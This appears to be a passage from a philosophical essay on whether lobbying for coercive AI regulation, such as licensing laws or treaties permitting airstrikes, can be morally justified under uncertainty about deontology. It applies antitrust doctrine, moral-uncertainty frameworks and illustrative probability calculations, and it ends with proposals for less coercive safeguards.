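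So if three large AI companies lobbied for a licence that only they could afford, their small rivals generally couldn't sue them under antitrust law for the lobbying. The doctrine has an exception for sham petitions, in which a company uses the government's procedures to hurt competitors and doesn't care about the result. For example, an AI company might file baseless objections to every rival's licence application, expecting to lose each time but hoping to cause delay. Under a test the Supreme Court set out for lawsuits in 1993, a judge considers the company's motives only if the suit was objectively baseless.

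Attempts to influence private rule-making can also fall outside the doctrine. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private standards association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the doctrine did not protect them. AI companies that rigged a vote on a private safety standard could face a similar lawsuit.

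Lobbying that passes the legal test can still fail a moral one. The three AI companies sincerely want the licence, so their petition isn't a sham, but if they want it only to crush their rivals, they fail Audi's test. In the railroad case, the Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the disguised publicity fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but still protected it.

The Court had good reasons to do so. Legislators need to hear from the people a law would affect, including selfish ones, and the American Constitution protects the right to petition the government. If competitors could sue over bad motives, judges would have to investigate the private thoughts of anyone who wrote to Congress. Honest people who couldn't afford a lawyer would probably be the first to stop writing. These are reasons not to punish lobbyists, and they would hold even if half of all lobbying were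 dishonest. Rawls keeps his duty of civility out of the law for a similar reason.

The advocate's letters would have the same protection in the United States. But if the two engineers wrote to her after their release and asked why she had wanted the cap, saying that she had a legal right to ask for it would not answer their question.

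## How much should the objection weigh with someone unsure which moral theory is right?

The objection to lobbying for enforceable AI rules depends on deontology, and many people are unsure whether deontology is true. Suppose an advocate of such rules mostly believes that the right act is whichever does the most good, but thinks deontology has some chance of being correct. She might be tempted to ignore the objection because she thinks the theory behind it is probably false.

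Someone who thinks deontology is probably false would be mistaken to ignore the objection for that reason. Similarly, it is a mistake to speed round a blind corner because the road is probably empty, since the driver would save only a little time and could severely injure someone. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that people should treat doubts about morality like doubts about facts. In one of their examples, a woman is sure that she must not eat any animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens count. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken. On their view, she should consider both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. An unlikely theory can therefore count heavily against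 an act that would be a grave wrong if the theory were true.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain before they vote. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 20% credence in a view that absolutely forbids pork, and the remaining 40% is split between two views on which animals matter. Her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

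### Why credence in deontology is the wrong number

To estimate the chance that her lobbying is seriously wrong on deontological grounds, an advocate needs to multiply her credence in deontology by the chance that, if deontology is true, this particular act is a serious wrong. If she gives deontology 20% credence, the result is below 20%, because deontology is not certain to condemn her lobbying. Kant, for one, defended public coercion.

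Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures are only illustrations. Suppose the advocate is lobbying for the licensing law that provides written reasons and a right of appeal. She thinks that if deontology is true, there is a 20% chance that enforcing the law would wrong people, perhaps because Simmons or Gaus is right about legitimacy. If it would, she sees a 25% chance that her own share in the wrong is serious. The chance that she shares seriously in a wrong is therefore 5% if deontology is true, and multiplying by her 20% credence in deontology gives 1%.

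Now suppose she lobbies for a treaty that allows airstrikes on countries that haven't joined it. She thinks that if deontology is true, there is an 80% chance that the strikes would be wrong. If they are wrong, she thinks there is a 50% chance that her share in the wrong would be serious, because the strikes would kill people. The chance that she would share seriously in a wrong is then 40% if deontology is true, and 8% after allowing for her doubt about deontology.

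| Credence in deontology | Lobbying for the licence (5%) | Lobbying for strikes (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 20% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 36% |

Lobbying for strikes is always eight times as risky as lobbying for a licence, because her credence in deontology multiplies the risk in both columns by the same amount. Someone nearly certain of deontology who asks for a licence therefore runs less risk of serious wrongdoing than someone with 20% credence in it who asks for strikes.

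The probability that lobbying is a serious wrong if deontology is true deserves at least as much attention as the credence in deontology itself. Someone who finds Gaus persuasive might put that probability at 60% for the licence. With 20% credence in deontology, the overall probability of serious wrong would be 12%, compared with 8% for strikes. If the treaty allowed strikes only with the Security Council's approval, the advocate might lower her 40% for strikes to 20%, which would reduce the overall probability from 8% to 4%.

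### Is a 1% chance enough to stop her?

That depends on how bad the wrong would be. Let the advocate's reasons for lobbying have a strength of 1 on average if it is not a serious wrong, and let the wrong count *S* against it if it is. If *p* is the chance of a serious wrong, she should lobby when

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × *S*.

If *p* is 1%, the objection outweighs her reasons for lobbying only if the wrong is more than 99 times as weighty as those reasons. If *p* is 8%, the threshold falls to 11.5 times. Helping to get innocent technicians killed could plausibly be that bad, unless the strikes would prevent something enormous. MacAskill and his co-authors similarly think it would be reckless to seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others, even for someone who leans towards the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it.

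*S* is difficult to estimate because it requires a comparison across moral theories, and Newberry and Ord point out that no method for making such comparisons is widely accepted. MacAskill and colleagues think these comparisons often make sense. The advocate can probably tell whether a wrong seems closer to ten or a thousand times as weighty as her reasons, but she shouldn't trust a calculation that depends on the difference between 90 and 110.

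An absolute constraint is harder to weigh. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure that he should, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If that theory makes lying infinitely bad, even 1% of infinity outweighs ten lives, which seems absurd. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die. The calculation then has infinities on both sides and gives no answer.

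The same problem arises without any moral doubt, for example if there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. The book offers no wholly satisfactory solution. But since nobody lets such chances dictate everything they do, an advocate need not let a 1% chance of an absolute ban on coercion settle what she does about AI. The moral parliament avoids the problem more directly, because a theory with one delegate in a hundred gets no extra votes for assigning higher stakes. However, when options are compared two at a time, the parliament's votes can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

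Even someone certain of deontology needs a way to deal with small chances of wrongdoing. Nozick saw no principled way to choose how much risk makes an act forbidden, but Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from the structure of the choice. In his example, you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise is the best possible result and breaking one is the worst. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, you ought to paint, because painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of reaching any given level of moral and personal value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

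Lobbying for the licence, at 5%, would easily pass this test, but lobbying for strikes, at 40%, would pass too. Tarsney admits that 50% looks far too lax for grave constraints, since a judge shouldn't sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and he leaves room for stricter rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes one model in which killing an innocent person counts 1,000 against an act, while saving lives counts at most 100 in its favour, however many lives it saves. An act that saves enough lives may then carry up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person. By that standard, a deontologist could lobby for the licence but not for the strikes.

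Some deontologists may distrust this multiplying because it resembles consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not put them off. A more important limitation is that the advocate's credences can help her decide what to do, but she can't offer them as a justification to everyone the law would bind. In *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, Barrett and Schmidt try to bring together the questions of what she should do and what she can justify to others.

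### The rights of people at risk

The calculation so far treats silence as morally safe. *Moral Uncertainty* warns against counting moral reasons on only one side, using vegetarianism as an example. Philosophers had argued that anyone with doubts about eating meat should give it up, because no moral view objects to eating vegetables. But buying meat causes farmers to raise more animals, and if those animals have happy lives, some views count their existence as good. So there may also be a moral reason to buy meat, and its strength depends on one's credence in those views.

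Deontology also gives the advocate reasons to speak up. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift. He asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They would refuse, but he at least asked them, and Häggström notes that Sam Altman has not asked eight billion people whether he may risk their lives. If people have a right against reckless endangerment, an AI company could violate it even if its model turned out to be harmless.

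Exposing people to some risks is compatible with respecting them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic may meet this condition, since most of the people it puts at risk also drive. An AI company's claim that everyone will benefit from new medicines doesn't show that the company may decide alone how much risk people should bear in return.

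Häggström suggests democratic consent, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Individual consent wouldn't work, since giving everyone a veto would stop almost any project that affects many people. A licensing law would fall short of Häggström's standard if voters had barely discussed AI, but it would still give the public more say than the company's board would.

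Deontologists usually treat a duty to protect people as weaker than a constraint against wronging them. A constraint gives me a stronger reason not to do something myself than to stop others from doing it. For example, a constraint against lying forbids me to lie even to prevent several other people from lying. So if lobbying for a law would seriously wrong the engineers, the advocate can't excuse it just by saying that an AI company would otherwise wrong someone else.

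There is also a practical reason for the difference. I can avoid coercing anyone today by leaving everyone alone, but I can't protect everyone in danger. A duty to protect therefore has to leave people some choice about whom to help and how. An engineer who spends her evenings making AI models safer might satisfy it without writing to a legislator.

A weaker duty can outweigh a stronger one if it is more likely to apply. Suppose that, if deontology is true, there is a 30% chance that the advocate has a duty to support the licence, and that neglecting this duty would be a quarter as bad as the serious wrong she might do by lobbying. If that wrong counts as 1, the deontological case for lobbying is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and the case against is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Deontology then favours lobbying on balance, so giving it more credence strengthens her reason to lobby.

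This result is fragile. If neglecting the duty were only a tenth as bad as the wrong, the case for lobbying would fall to 0.03 and deontology would count against lobbying. The result for strikes is much more secure. With the same 30% chance, neglecting the duty would have to be a third worse than helping to bring about a wrongful strike before deontology favoured lobbying for one. Few deontologists would accept that. The duty to protect people does not always favour regulation, because a long pause could also lead to the deaths of sick people.

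### Cheap ways to lower the risk of wrongdoing

The advocate can also change what she asks for. In Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make a deal with a small minority. Twenty deontologists in a parliament of a hundred couldn't block a licensing law, but they could ask for changes that the other eighty would hardly mind.

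Suppose such changes reduce the law's benefits by 2% but cut the chance that lobbying is seriously wrong, if deontology is true, from 5% to 2%. For someone who thinks deontology has a 20% chance of being true, the overall chance that lobbying is seriously wrong falls from 1% to 0.4%. If that wrong would weigh 50 times as much as the reasons for lobbying, the net case for lobbying rises from 0.49 to about 0.78, where 1 is the weight of those reasons before the changes. So the changes are worth making even for someone who thinks deontology is probably false.

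She could start by asking for the least coercive measure that works. If a fine on the company would stop an unlicensed run as reliably as a prison term for its engineers, she should ask for the fine. If only prison would deter the managers, the law could imprison only the people who decided to defy an order, not their staff. But she shouldn't choose a less effective measure just because it is gentler, since a law that coerces people without reducing the danger is harder to justify than one that works.

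Early judicial review, which the FRONTIER Act mostly postpones, would have few drawbacks. The advocate could ask for a judge to hear the company within a week. The order stopping the run would stay in force until then, so the hearing itself would add no danger. The judge might wrongly let a dangerous run resume, but the law could reduce this risk by keeping the order in force for a few more days while the government appealed.

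An expiry date needs more care. If the law lapsed after three years unless renewed, its supporters would have to show that the danger was still real, but it could also lapse because the legislature was deadlocked over something else. Requiring a renewal vote several months before the expiry date would reduce that risk. The advocate could also ask for the prison terms to expire sooner than the duty to report large training runs, since the reporting duty would do people less harm if it outlasted the danger.

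Compensation is probably the easiest request to defend to someone who cares only about results. If the licensing office wrongly delays five harmless models a year, and each delay costs about $4 million, a fund of $20 million a year would cover the losses. A small fee on every licence could pay for it. The fund should also cover people the state wrongly imprisons and researchers who lose their livelihood because a rule closes their field. Compensation makes a harsh penalty less unjust but not acceptable, because money can't give anyone back two years in prison.

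These changes would do little for someone killed in an airstrike. An advocate of a treaty could lower her risk of serious wrongdoing far more by leaving strikes out of her proposal. But if she thinks the treaty would fail without them, she would give up a lot by leaving them out.
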